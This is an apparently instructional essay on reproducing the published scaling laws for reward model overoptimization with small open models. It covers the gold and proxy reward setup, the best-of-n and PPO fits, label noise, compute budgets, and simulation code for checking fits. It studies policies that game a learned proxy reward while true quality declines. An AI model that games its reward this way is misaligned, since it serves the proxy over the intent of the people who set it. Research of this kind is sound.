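# Fitting published reward overoptimization curves to small-scale experiments

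## The published curves and what they claim

Paying people to judge every answer from a language model would cost too much, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate human judges. They then optimize the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The answers improve at first, but if optimization continues, they can get worse while their scores keep rising. This failure is called reward model overoptimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

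In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that as a model is optimized against a reward model, its true quality rises and then falls along a curve with two coefficients. The curve has one formula when the experimenter selects among the model's answers and another when reinforcement learning changes the model. Lambert presents this as the seminal paper on the subject in *Lecture 9* of his course on training language models from human feedback.

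### Gold and proxy reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Structurally it is a language model with an extra output that produces the number. It learns from comparisons, where one comparison consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. Training fits the scores r so that the gap between two of them gives the probability of a preference:

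P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

When two responses' scores differ by 1, the judge has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. A difference of 2 raises that chance to 88%. The formula uses only the difference, so a score of 1.3 means nothing by itself, and researchers can put the zero wherever they like.

The policy (a term from reinforcement learning) is the model that writes the responses. The initial policy is that model before any optimization against a reward model.

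Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of the responses at many points during optimization. Using human judges for this is expensive, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. Gao and colleagues instead used a large, fixed reward model, called the gold reward model, whose scores define the true reward. The gold model labels comparisons between responses, a usually smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the optimizer uses only the proxy's scores. The experimenter then scores the same responses with both models. In this setting, overoptimization is the part of optimization where proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls.

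Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting. According to *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, an overfitted model does worse on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an overoptimized policy does get better at earning proxy reward, which was the wrong objective.

Because a gold reward model stands in for people, this method does not measure any difference between the gold model's scores and human intent. In the conference version of the paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) add that the method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. This matters more for a student than it did for OpenAI, since a small memory budget may leave the two models nearly equal in size.

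### Two ways to optimize, and a way to measure how far

Best-of-n sampling leaves the initial policy's weights alone. For each prompt the experimenter samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means harder optimization. Gao and colleagues print an example in which a weak proxy of 12 million parameters picks answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the winner is a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it is some nonsense about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. By n = 30,000 a pothole has taken over, at 0.95 and 0.55. Gold scores on a single prompt jump about like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. (The gold model also puts the pothole above the sponge, which few human judges would.)

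Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The algorithm in the 2022 work is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes responses, the proxy scores them, and PPO adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, while keeping each update small. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

Values of n and counts of training steps have no common scale. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimized policy π from the initial policy:

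KL = average, over responses y that π writes to prompts x, of log( π(y | x) / π_init(y | x) )

KL is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that the initial policy would rarely write. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post on the mathematics of best-of-n, offers a helpful special case: if someone draws from the initial policy until a response lands in some chosen subset, the KL is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. Accepting only one response in eight therefore costs log 8, or 2.08 nats. Best-of-n is a softer form of the same filtering, and its KL follows from n alone:

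KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

By this formula, best-of-8 sampling has a KL divergence of 1.20 nats. Mroueh (2024) showed in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is in general an upper bound and is exact only under conditions such as a continuous distribution of rewards, though most experimental work treats it as exact. Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so the experimenter has to estimate the KL divergence by averaging the log ratio over sampled responses.

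KL grows at very different rates in the two methods. Best-of-n needs n of about 60,000 to reach 10 nats. In PPO without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to gain gold reward and to lose it; Lambert puts the difference in the published figures at about a factor of ten. A policy can drift in directions that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, and this drift still adds to KL. KL is therefore good enough for ordering the points along one method's curve, but not for comparing the amount of optimization between methods.

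### The 2022 experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project on training GPT-3 to follow instructions. The prompts came from the same project and covered a broad range of written tasks. In the main experiments, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it for two epochs on human-written answers before optimization.

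The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers also trained two smaller proxies but excluded them because they barely beat chance at predicting the labels and did not fit the trend. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. The researchers trained the proxies on 90,000 of these pairs and held out the other 10,000 to measure validation loss. They also tried drawing the labels at random, as an inconsistent human judge would, but the results were noisier.

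After the runs, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. A gold reward of 0.8 is therefore 0.8 standard deviations above the initial policy's average. The paper describes the scaling as unnecessary in hindsight. A replication can skip it, but its coefficients will then be in different units from the published ones, and only the ratio α/β, in which the reward unit cancels, will be comparable.

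When developers run PPO, they commonly subtract a penalty proportional to KL from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues set that penalty to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except one set that studied it. In that set, the penalty acted like early stopping. The policy stopped at a lower KL, but its gold reward at any given KL was no better. They warn that this finding could be quite sensitive to hyperparameters, and they left most of PPO's settings at their defaults.

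### The two formulas

Write d for the square root of KL. For best-of-n, the mean gold reward followed

gold reward = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

gold reward = d(α − β log d)

with a natural logarithm. Each proxy and each method gets its own α and β, so an α of 0.8 from best-of-n and an α of 0.3 from PPO are not two readings of one quantity. Loosely, α sets the early gain and β the later loss. In the best-of-n form, α is exactly the slope at the origin. The RL form has infinite slope there, and the researchers say that it probably fails near zero. Its α has a plainer meaning at d = 1, where the logarithm vanishes: it is the predicted gold reward at a KL of 1 nat. For that reason a student who computes KL in bits will fit a different α to the same data, and the difference will involve β as well.

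The choice of d = √KL over KL goes back to Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues found that reward rose almost linearly with √KL in their training runs, and they explained this by considering a small change δ to the policy. KL is zero at δ = 0 and cannot be negative, so it has no linear term and starts off like δ². Reward usually does have a linear term, because the initial policy has not been optimized for reward and so is unlikely to be at a maximum. For small δ, the change in reward is then roughly proportional to δ, and therefore to √KL. A gold curve plotted against d starts as a straight line, which makes the later bend easy to see, whereas the same curve plotted against KL would leave the origin vertically.

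There is a second reason, which does not depend on δ being small. Mroueh proved that if rewards under the initial policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then no policy at a given KL can gain more than σ√(2·KL), which is about 1.41σd. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reach the same bound in a model where response rewards are independent normal draws. The argument is short. For every positive t,

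gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL). The bound holds for gold reward as for any other reward. It also gives a cheap check on a replication: if the gold scores have unit variance and look roughly normal, a best-of-n α well above 1.4 points to a mistake somewhere in the pipeline.

### Where the curves peak

Both peaks follow from setting a derivative to zero, with β positive. For best-of-n the derivative of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

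d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the derivative of αd − βd log d is α − β log d − β. It vanishes when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with height β times that d.

A best-of-n curve with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 peaks at d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats and an n of about 147, with a height of 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. An RL curve with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 peaks at d = e², about 7.4, which is a KL of about 55 nats, with a height of 0.74. These coefficients are round numbers for illustration, not published fits.

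| KL (nats) | d | n that reaches this KL | Best-of-n form (α = 0.8, β = 0.2) | RL form (α = 0.3, β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 147 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 60,000 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 55 | 7.4 | out of reach | – | 0.74 |
| 100 | 10.0 | out of reach | – | 0.70 |
| 400 | 20.0 | out of reach | – | 0.01 |

A best-of-n curve falls back to zero at twice the d of its peak, which is four times the KL. An RL curve falls back to zero at e times the d of its peak, which is about 7.4 times the KL.

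Both the 2022 arXiv version and the conference version of Gao and colleagues' paper have an error in the caption of a figure showing maximum best-of-n gold scores. The caption gives the maximum as α/(2β), which is the location of the maximum rather than its value. Code that used this expression for the best score would report 2 in the example above, where the formula gives 0.8.

Because the formula for the RL peak contains an exponential, small changes in β can move the predicted peak a long way. Lowering β by 10% in the example, from 0.1 to 0.09, moves it from a KL of 55 to a KL of 106. The same 10% reduction in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 4 to 4.9. A predicted RL peak that lies beyond the measured data therefore deserves much less trust than the size of the fitting errors might suggest.

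Rescaling each curve by the d and height of its own peak removes the coefficients α and β, which only set the peak's position and height. If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the best-of-n form as a fraction of peak height is x(2 − x), and the RL form is x(1 − log x). Halfway to the peak, the best-of-n form must be at 75% of its maximum and the RL form at 85%. At one and a half times the peak's d, the figures are 75% and 89%.

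### What α and β might mean

Gao and colleagues interpret each coefficient using a taxonomy of Goodhart effects from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, but their experiments do not test this interpretation. "Regressional" Goodhart arises when the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, so that selecting on the proxy selects partly for noise. If both parts are normally distributed, the share of any proxy gain that carries over to gold is the gold variance divided by the sum of the two variances, or half when the variances are equal. Such noise slows the gain in gold reward but cannot reverse it. The researchers therefore take the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α as a measure of regressional Goodhart. They attribute the fall in gold reward to "extremal" Goodhart, in which optimized responses move away from those the proxy was trained on, and regularities it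 learned there, such as longer answers being better, stop holding. They take β to reflect mostly this effect. The interpretation of α is itself somewhat loose, because straight lines did not fit the proxy scores well. When a reader of Leo Gao's post *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* objected that Goodhart effects need not separate so neatly, Gao agreed in part, saying that some regressional effects separate cleanly and that the rest is "a bit blurry". The conference version keeps the interpretation of α and drops the one of β.

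### Three claims to reproduce

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas empirically, by trying candidates on all their curves and keeping the ones that fitted and extrapolated best. A later run at much higher n tested the best-of-n form, but they picked the RL form after seeing the whole data set, as they acknowledge in the conference version. In his post, Gao says he suspects there are deeper theoretical reasons for both forms. So far, theory has explained only the rise. The bound that Aouad and colleagues derive grows with √KL up to a ceiling set by the number of comparisons. This is as compatible with a plateau as with a fall, and the bound contains neither βd nor β log d. A student is therefore testing an empirical regularity, which consists of three claims that can hold or fail separately.

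The weakest claim is that gold reward climbs, turns once and declines while proxy reward keeps rising. This claim needs no formula. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives it some theoretical support by proving that, under stated conditions on the sampling method, expected true reward has at most one interior turning point as optimization increases. This result also allows a curve that only rises, which a small run can easily produce by stopping early. In the best-of-n example, gold reward is 0.79 at n = 64 and still rising. At n = 1,000 it has fallen only to 0.76, which is 0.04 standard deviations below the peak, and modest sampling noise would hide that drop.

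The specific formula is a stronger claim. Its two coefficients can put a peak of any height at any positive d, so matching the peak in the data is little evidence for the formula, and the evidence has to come from the shape on either side. Even good data may not distinguish the formula from alternatives. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) fitted the RL form to results from methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The RL form had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but about the same error as a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n form.

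The remaining claim, from Gao and colleagues, is that the coefficients change smoothly with the size of the proxy, except for the RL α, which hardly changes. They change less smoothly with the number of comparisons. To reproduce this, a student has to train several proxies, fit a curve to each, and get the uncertainty in each coefficient below the differences between proxies. One proxy is not enough to test the claim, however well its curve fits. Part of the trend can be checked without the right formula, because if larger proxies reach higher peaks at larger d, the raw curves will show it.

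## Building the experiment on a student budget

OpenAI never released the GPT-3 models behind the 2022 curves, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment exactly. A student has to rebuild it from open models, and most of the choices involved shift the curve or change its units. Two research groups have published pipelines small enough to copy.

### Two pipelines to copy

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether combining the scores of several proxies reduces overoptimization, using ordinary single-proxy curves as a baseline. Their policy was the 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. Their gold model was the 7-billion-parameter human-preference reward model from AlpacaFarm, a kit for simulating human feedback. They fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 demonstrations, sampled two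 responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and labelled the pairs with the gold model. They then trained proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters for five epochs, reaching 60–75% validation accuracy. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL of 8.4 nats, and PPO for 3,000 steps. The conference version of the paper (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) links to their code.

In an appendix to the paper, Coste and colleagues reproduce the 2022 results. For best-of-n, they varied the size of the proxy with the data fixed, then the amount of data with the proxy fixed at 44 million parameters, and averaged over five seeds. For PPO, they varied only the data, with three runs per setting. They report trends similar to those of Gao and colleagues. However, they flipped 25% of the labels at random for the best-of-n curves, because they had found overoptimization hard to observe without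 this noise, even with n in the thousands. A student who uses clean labels and can only reach n = 1,000 may therefore see the best-of-n curve rise without falling. The appendix is good evidence that gold reward rises and then falls with open models too, but it does not test the formulas, because it does not report fitted values of α and β.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a smaller version of the same design in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* to study what happens when developers repeatedly collect new labels on the optimized policy's responses, retrain the proxy and optimize again. They used a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. In each of four rounds, they labelled responses to 1,000 instructions and ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a tiny KL penalty. They repeated nearly every configuration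 with eight seeds. A student can stop after the first round, which is essentially the 2022 reinforcement learning experiment with far fewer comparisons. Overoptimization is easy to see in that round because the gold score collapses below zero beyond a KL of about 200 nats.

University courses work at about this scale. Stanford's *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, the 2025 default project for CS224R, limits students to Qwen 2.5 0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. In one half of the project, they train a reward model on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data, optimize the policy against it, and score the results with a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA. This is close to a proxy–gold experiment. The main difference is that the proxy learns from UltraFeedback's labels instead of the large model's. In a spring 2026 assignment at NYU, students fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter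 Qwen model, with reinforcement learning as the last step.

No class report or blog post appears to give fitted α and β from a run of this kind. One reason may be that many classes now optimize rewards that a program can check. The NYU assignment does this, and so does the other half of the Stanford project, an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. *Test-Time Selection and Curriculum Learning for RL Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Kaushik and Goyal, 2026) and *Curriculum RLOO on Countdown* both use that puzzle. When a program checks the answer, there is no learned proxy to overoptimize. A student who publishes coefficients can therefore compare them only with the 2022 values, which came from OpenAI's unreleased models.

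### Gold model and policy

The gold model defines the true reward, so it must stay the same from the first label to the last score. The easiest way to ensure this is to download the model's weights. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters fits on one GPU (8 billion parameters take about 16 GB in 16-bit precision). The AlpacaFarm model is the natural choice for comparing results with those of Coste and colleagues. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of open reward models from 2025, includes a newer model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

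Aouad and colleagues used a much larger gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, in their September 2026 experiments. Its weights take about 140 GB, so running it requires at least two large GPUs. Students can instead pay for hosted access, and NVIDIA's service gave CS224R students 100,000 free calls to an earlier version. But a host can update or withdraw a model mid-experiment, and 100,000 calls will not cover every response in the best-of-n budget worked out below.

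Taking the gold model and the proxies from different families also helps. Gao and colleagues built all of theirs on GPT-3, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason results from the synthetic setting might not transfer to real use. Aouad and colleagues paired a Llama gold model with Qwen proxies, so the gold model and proxies at least did not start from the same pretrained weights.

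The policy can be small. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, although the larger policy gained less from optimization. Wolf and colleagues cite this result to justify their 410-million-parameter policy, but it is weak evidence for a policy that small because Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, both larger. The budget is a stronger reason to use a small policy, since the policy has to write every response in the experiment.

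Among current models, the smaller Qwen3 base models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) are reasonable candidates. A base model only continues text, so the student first has to fine-tune it on demonstrations. The student can skip that step with an instruct model, and Aouad and colleagues used one, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. But developers have usually already trained such a model towards human preferences, which may leave gold reward little room to rise. It also weakens the argument for a straight start in d, which depends on the initial policy not already being near a maximum.

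A small pilot will show whether a policy is usable. The student samples 16 responses to each of 50 prompts and compares the gold scores within each prompt. If the 16 scores barely differ, best-of-n selection can barely raise the gold score.

Sampling settings are part of the initial policy too. For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9, which at each step drops the least likely tokens that make up the last tenth of the probability. During PPO training they sampled without this cut-off. The best-of-n KL formula gives the divergence from the distribution that produced the samples, so their two curves start from slightly different policies. A student plotting both methods together should use the same settings for both, and the simplest choice is temperature 1 with no cut-off.

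### Proxy sizes

The 2022 coefficients followed roughly logarithmic trends in proxy size, so seeing a trend requires a wide range of sizes. Gao and colleagues' largest proxy was 1,000 times the size of their smallest. The ratio was about 190 for Coste and colleagues and less than 7 for Aouad and colleagues, who used Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Although Pythia is older, dating from 2023, it is still the better choice here because it starts at 14 million parameters, while Qwen3 starts at 600 million. Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters span a factor of 100 and were all trained on the same text.

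Parameters are easy to miscount because papers count them differently. The 44-million-parameter proxy of Coste and colleagues and the 70-million-parameter proxy of Wolf and colleagues are the same Pythia model, and Wolf and colleagues started from the checkpoint that Coste and colleagues had published. The smaller count excludes the 26-million-parameter matrix that turns the model's internal state into predictions of the next token, which Coste and colleagues removed because a reward model does not need it. The table that turns input tokens into vectors is just as large, which leaves only about 18 million parameters in the layers that do the processing. In their 7-million-parameter proxy, the input table holds nearly all the parameters and the layers hold about 1 million. Going from the smaller of these proxies to the larger is a sixfold increase if the input table is counted and about a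 sixteenfold increase if only the layers are. The student can use either count, provided they state it and use it throughout, but a slope against log size will depend on the choice.

Before any optimization, each proxy needs a check of how often it agrees with the gold model on held-out pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error near 50% is 1.6 percentage points, so a proxy that scores 52% may have learned nothing. A proxy can also be too accurate for this experiment. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that further training on 20,000 gold-labelled comparisons raised a small reward model's agreement with the gold model from 73.6% to 85.7%. That model was built on DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder. A larger DeBERTa reward model agreed 95.2% of the time. Gold reward would probably peak very late under such a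 proxy, perhaps at an n beyond a student's compute budget, so weaker proxies are more useful for observing the decline.

### Prompts and comparisons

The prompts used to measure the curve must not appear in the proxy's training data. AlpacaFarm makes this simple because it has separate splits for demonstrations, preference labels, reinforcement learning and validation. Its instructions are mostly short and easy, which suits a policy with less than a billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues took their prompts from Arena 140K, a public data set that includes code and mathematics. A very small policy may answer many of these prompts so badly that the differences between its responses mean little.

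Papers also differ in how they spread comparisons over prompts. Coste and colleagues drew one pair of responses per prompt. Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs from each set. A training set of 20,000 comparisons would therefore cover 20,000 prompts in the first design and 67 in the second, and there is no reason to expect both to produce the same curve. Each comparison takes two fresh responses either way, so using more prompts requires no extra sampling and gives the proxy more varied training data. Aouad and colleagues also excluded pairs with identical responses, a precaution worth copying because small policies produce many such pairs when the prompt has an obvious short answer.

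About 20,000 comparisons is a sensible size for a first experiment. Gao and colleagues trained on 90,000, but their proxy reward models did only slightly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000, so a student should stay well above that number.

### Labels

The deterministic rule in the 2022 experiment always labels the response with the higher gold score as preferred. Labels can instead be drawn at random, with probabilities from the preference formula for reward models, using gold scores in place of r. Sampled labels are more like those of human judges, who often disagree about close calls and seldom about clear ones. Aouad and colleagues tried both rules, and 33.6% of their sampled labels contradicted the deterministic ones. They drew each label once and kept it fixed, so that the proxy could not average out the noise by training on the same pair with different labels.

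The amount of label noise depends on the scale of the gold scores. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, sampled labels contradict the gold scores in about 27% of pairs, compared with about 17% if the standard deviation is 2. Rescaling the scores before sampling therefore changes the experiment. Students should record the share of contradicted labels whether or not they rescale.

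Coste and colleagues add a different kind of noise by flipping 25% of labels at random. The flips affect clear pairs as often as close ones, so even when one answer is much better, the label favors the worse one a quarter of the time. Under the sampling rule, a pair whose scores differ by 4 gets the wrong label less than 2% of the time. Flips also change the meaning of validation accuracy. If the validation labels are flipped at the same rate, a proxy that agrees with the gold model at rate a will score 0.25 + 0.5a. A perfect proxy then gets 75%, and an accuracy of 60% corresponds to 70% agreement. Measuring accuracy on clean labels is safer, whatever labels the proxy was trained on.

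The main runs should use deterministic labels so that their coefficients can be compared with the 2022 ones. If the best-of-n curve never turns down, an extra run with 25% of the labels flipped may show the decline, as it did for Coste and colleagues. That run is a different experiment, so its α and β should not go on the same trend line as those from the main runs.

### Score normalization

Both formulas give zero at d = 0 and have no constant term, so the gold score of the initial policy must be zero before fitting. The usual transformation is

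gold reward = (g − m) / s

where g is a raw gold score, m is the mean gold score of the initial policy on the evaluation prompts, and s is the standard deviation of its gold scores. Subtracting m is necessary, because any offset that remains will distort both coefficients. Both formulas are linear in α and β, so dividing the scores by s divides both coefficients by s, while the peak stays at the same d. Suppose a fit to centered but unscaled scores gives α = 2.4 and β = 0.6, and s is 3. The normalized values are then 0.8 and 0.2, and there is no need to repeat the fit. All points on all curves must share one s, taken from the initial policy. Recomputing it for each optimized policy would change the units along the curve.

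Gold reward can be measured in units of its standard deviation within each prompt or its standard deviation pooled over all responses to all prompts. Stanford warns its students that a higher score from the Nemotron model means a better response only when the prompt is the same. Mean gold rewards can still be compared along the curve if every point uses the same prompts, because each prompt's offset cancels. But the pooled standard deviation includes those offsets. If the variance within prompts and the variance between prompts are both 1, the pooled standard deviation is 1.41, and an α of 0.8 in within-prompt units becomes 0.57. The within-prompt standard deviation makes more sense for best-of-n, which chooses only among responses to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues do not specify which one they used. A student should report both, and should not read much into a difference of this size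 from the published α.

Proxy scores need centering too, and their scale is a separate problem. Deterministic labels don't record how close a pair was, so training can often reduce the loss just by stretching all the score gaps. Gao and colleagues corrected this after the runs by multiplying each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that the preference probabilities computed from the proxy best matched those computed from the gold scores on held-out pairs. This rescaling doesn't change which response best-of-n selects, so it doesn't affect the gold curve and matters only for plotting proxy reward next to it. In PPO with a KL penalty, however, doubling the proxy's scores before the run has the same effect as halving the penalty.

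*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) excludes its earlier fits of curves against KL from its quantitative evidence because the preprocessing behind the horizontal coordinates could not be fully reconstructed. A student can avoid this problem by saving every response with its prompt, its raw gold and proxy scores and, for reinforcement learning, its log-probabilities under both policies.

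### The compute budget

Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 GPUs to generate 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with the proxy and gold models. That is 12.5 million responses, or roughly 18,000 an hour. At this rate, a student could generate and score 180,000 responses in ten hours, enough for about 700 prompts at n = 256 or 180 prompts at n = 1,000.

Raising n from 256 to 1,000 increases the KL from 4.5 to 5.9 nats and d only from 2.1 to 2.4, but for the same number of responses it leaves a quarter as many prompts. If the winners' gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the standard error of their mean is about 0.04 with 700 prompts and 0.07 with 180. In the earlier example with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score had fallen only 0.04 from its peak by n = 1,000. Comparing two values of n on the same prompts is more precise than these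 standard errors suggest, because much of the variation between prompts cancels. Aouad and colleagues instead used only 128 evaluation prompts, with 8,192 responses each. That is about a million responses, or 58 hours at the rate of Coste and colleagues, and their policy was larger.

Best-of-n suits a small budget because the policy never changes, so one pool of responses, with one set of gold scores, can be used for every proxy, seed and n up to the size of the pool. Each additional proxy requires only its own training and one pass over the stored responses. In reinforcement learning, every combination of proxy and seed needs its own run. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one A100 for the four rounds of a single seed, plus about 18 hours for gold scoring, which is about 13 hours per round if the time divides evenly.

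| Part of the experiment | Size | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Responses for 20,000 comparisons | 40,000 responses | 2 |
| Best-of-n pool, shared by all proxies | 700 prompts × 256 responses | 10 |
| PPO, one proxy and one seed | 6,000 steps | 13 |
| PPO, four proxies and three seeds | 12 runs | about 160 |

These figures leave out training the proxies, which takes little compute at the smaller sizes. Given these figures, it seems best to run best-of-n in full first, then PPO on perhaps two proxies, with several seeds each because individual runs vary. Scoring fewer checkpoints, or using 500 evaluation prompts instead of the 2,000 that Wolf and colleagues used, would also noticeably reduce the compute PPO needs. Stanford gives each CS224R student $100 of cloud credit and expects it to buy more than 200 GPU hours. At less than 50 cents an hour, those GPUs are probably slower than an A100,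 so one student's credit wouldn't cover the full PPO grid, though the combined credit of a team of three perhaps would.

Each score from a hosted gold model uses up a call, so the way to save there is to score fewer responses. In a pool of 1,000 responses, the winner at n = 64 or above comes from the proxy's top 100 more than 99% of the time. A student can buy gold scores for those 100 and for a random sample of the rest, which is enough to estimate the points at small n. Each proxy has its own top 100, so the student has to select responses again for each one.

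Newer inference software should shorten all these times, but the speed-up depends on the setup. Coste and colleagues' rate was about 5 responses a second, with each response capped at 256 tokens, so they generated at most 1,300 tokens a second. Stanford recommends vLLM or SGLang, two open programs that process many requests together, over the standard generation function in Hugging Face's library, but doesn't say how much faster they are. With a policy of about a billion parameters, an A100 running either program should generate several times as many tokens a second as Coste and colleagues did. Gold scoring then becomes the bottleneck. If generation took 80% of the original time and becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes only 3.6 times faster. Ten hours would then cover about 2,500 prompts at n = 256 instead of 700. A student can get a better estimate than any published figure by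 timing the generation and scoring of 1,000 responses, which takes a few minutes.

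## Checking the fitting code on simulated rewards

Fitting code returns an α and a β even when it has a bug or the formula does not suit the data. Students can learn to recognize both problems by first running the code on simulated scores, where they know the right answer. The simulations here replace each response with two random numbers, a gold score and a proxy score, and run in seconds on a laptop.

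In the simplest check, which needs no random numbers, the student computes d(0.8 − 0.2d) at a few values of d and confirms that the fit returns 0.8 and 0.2. Typing in the values of d from the table below is better than computing them with the function under test, because a mistake in that function would otherwise cancel out. The same check works for the RL form.

### Independent Gaussian error

In the standard simulation, the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions. One number, the correlation ρ between gold and proxy scores for responses to the same prompt, describes how good the proxy is. This Python code runs the simulation and fits the best-of-n form:

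```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
rho, sets = 0.7, 10000
ns = np.array([2, 4, 16, 64, 256, 1000])
gain = []
for n in ns:
    gold = rng.standard_normal((sets, n))
    noise = rng.standard_normal((sets, n))
    proxy = rho * gold + np.sqrt(1 - rho**2) * noise
    best = proxy.argmax(axis=1)
    gain.append(gold[np.arange(sets), best].mean())
d = np.sqrt(np.log(ns) - (ns - 1) / ns)
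X = np.column_stack([d, -d**2])
alpha, beta = np.linalg.lstsq(X, np.array(gain), rcond=None)[0]
```

The expected result follows from what Gao and colleagues call the regressional Goodhart identity. If the gold reward X and the error Z are independent and normal, then among responses with proxy score s,

mean gold reward = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

They also prove an approximate version for small bounded errors. The fraction on the right equals ρ². On average, the winner among n responses has a proxy score m(n) standard deviations above the mean, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. One standard deviation of the proxy score is 1/ρ times that of the gold score, so the gold gain is ρ² · m(n)/ρ, or

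gold gain = ρ · m(n)

in gold standard deviations.

The maximum itself comes from an integral, the rank-one case of a formula in John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022):

m(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution.

| n | d | m(n) | m(n)/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
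| 64 | 1.78 | 2.34 | 1.32 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 2.83 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 1.33 |

A table hosted by the University of Washington lists m(n) up to n = 39, but its entry for n = 3 is misprinted as 0.346 instead of 0.846. For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation m(n) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

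The ratio in the last column barely changes, so the gold curve is almost a straight line in d. It bends slightly upward because the ratio rises slowly towards √2 as n grows. With ρ = 0.7, the fit returns α ≈ 0.89 and β ≈ −0.02. The peak formula α/(2β) then gives a negative d, which means there is no peak, and the code should report that instead of the number. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' point that independent Gaussian error cannot make gold reward fall.

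Students can check whether ρ = 0.7 is realistic by converting it to an agreement rate and comparing that with the rate they measure on held-out pairs. For Gaussian scores, the agreement rate is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or about 75% here. In the simulation, the standard error of β is about 0.02 with 700 sets of responses drawn separately for each n up to 256. A fitted β of 0.2 would therefore be hard to explain as sampling noise around a straight line.

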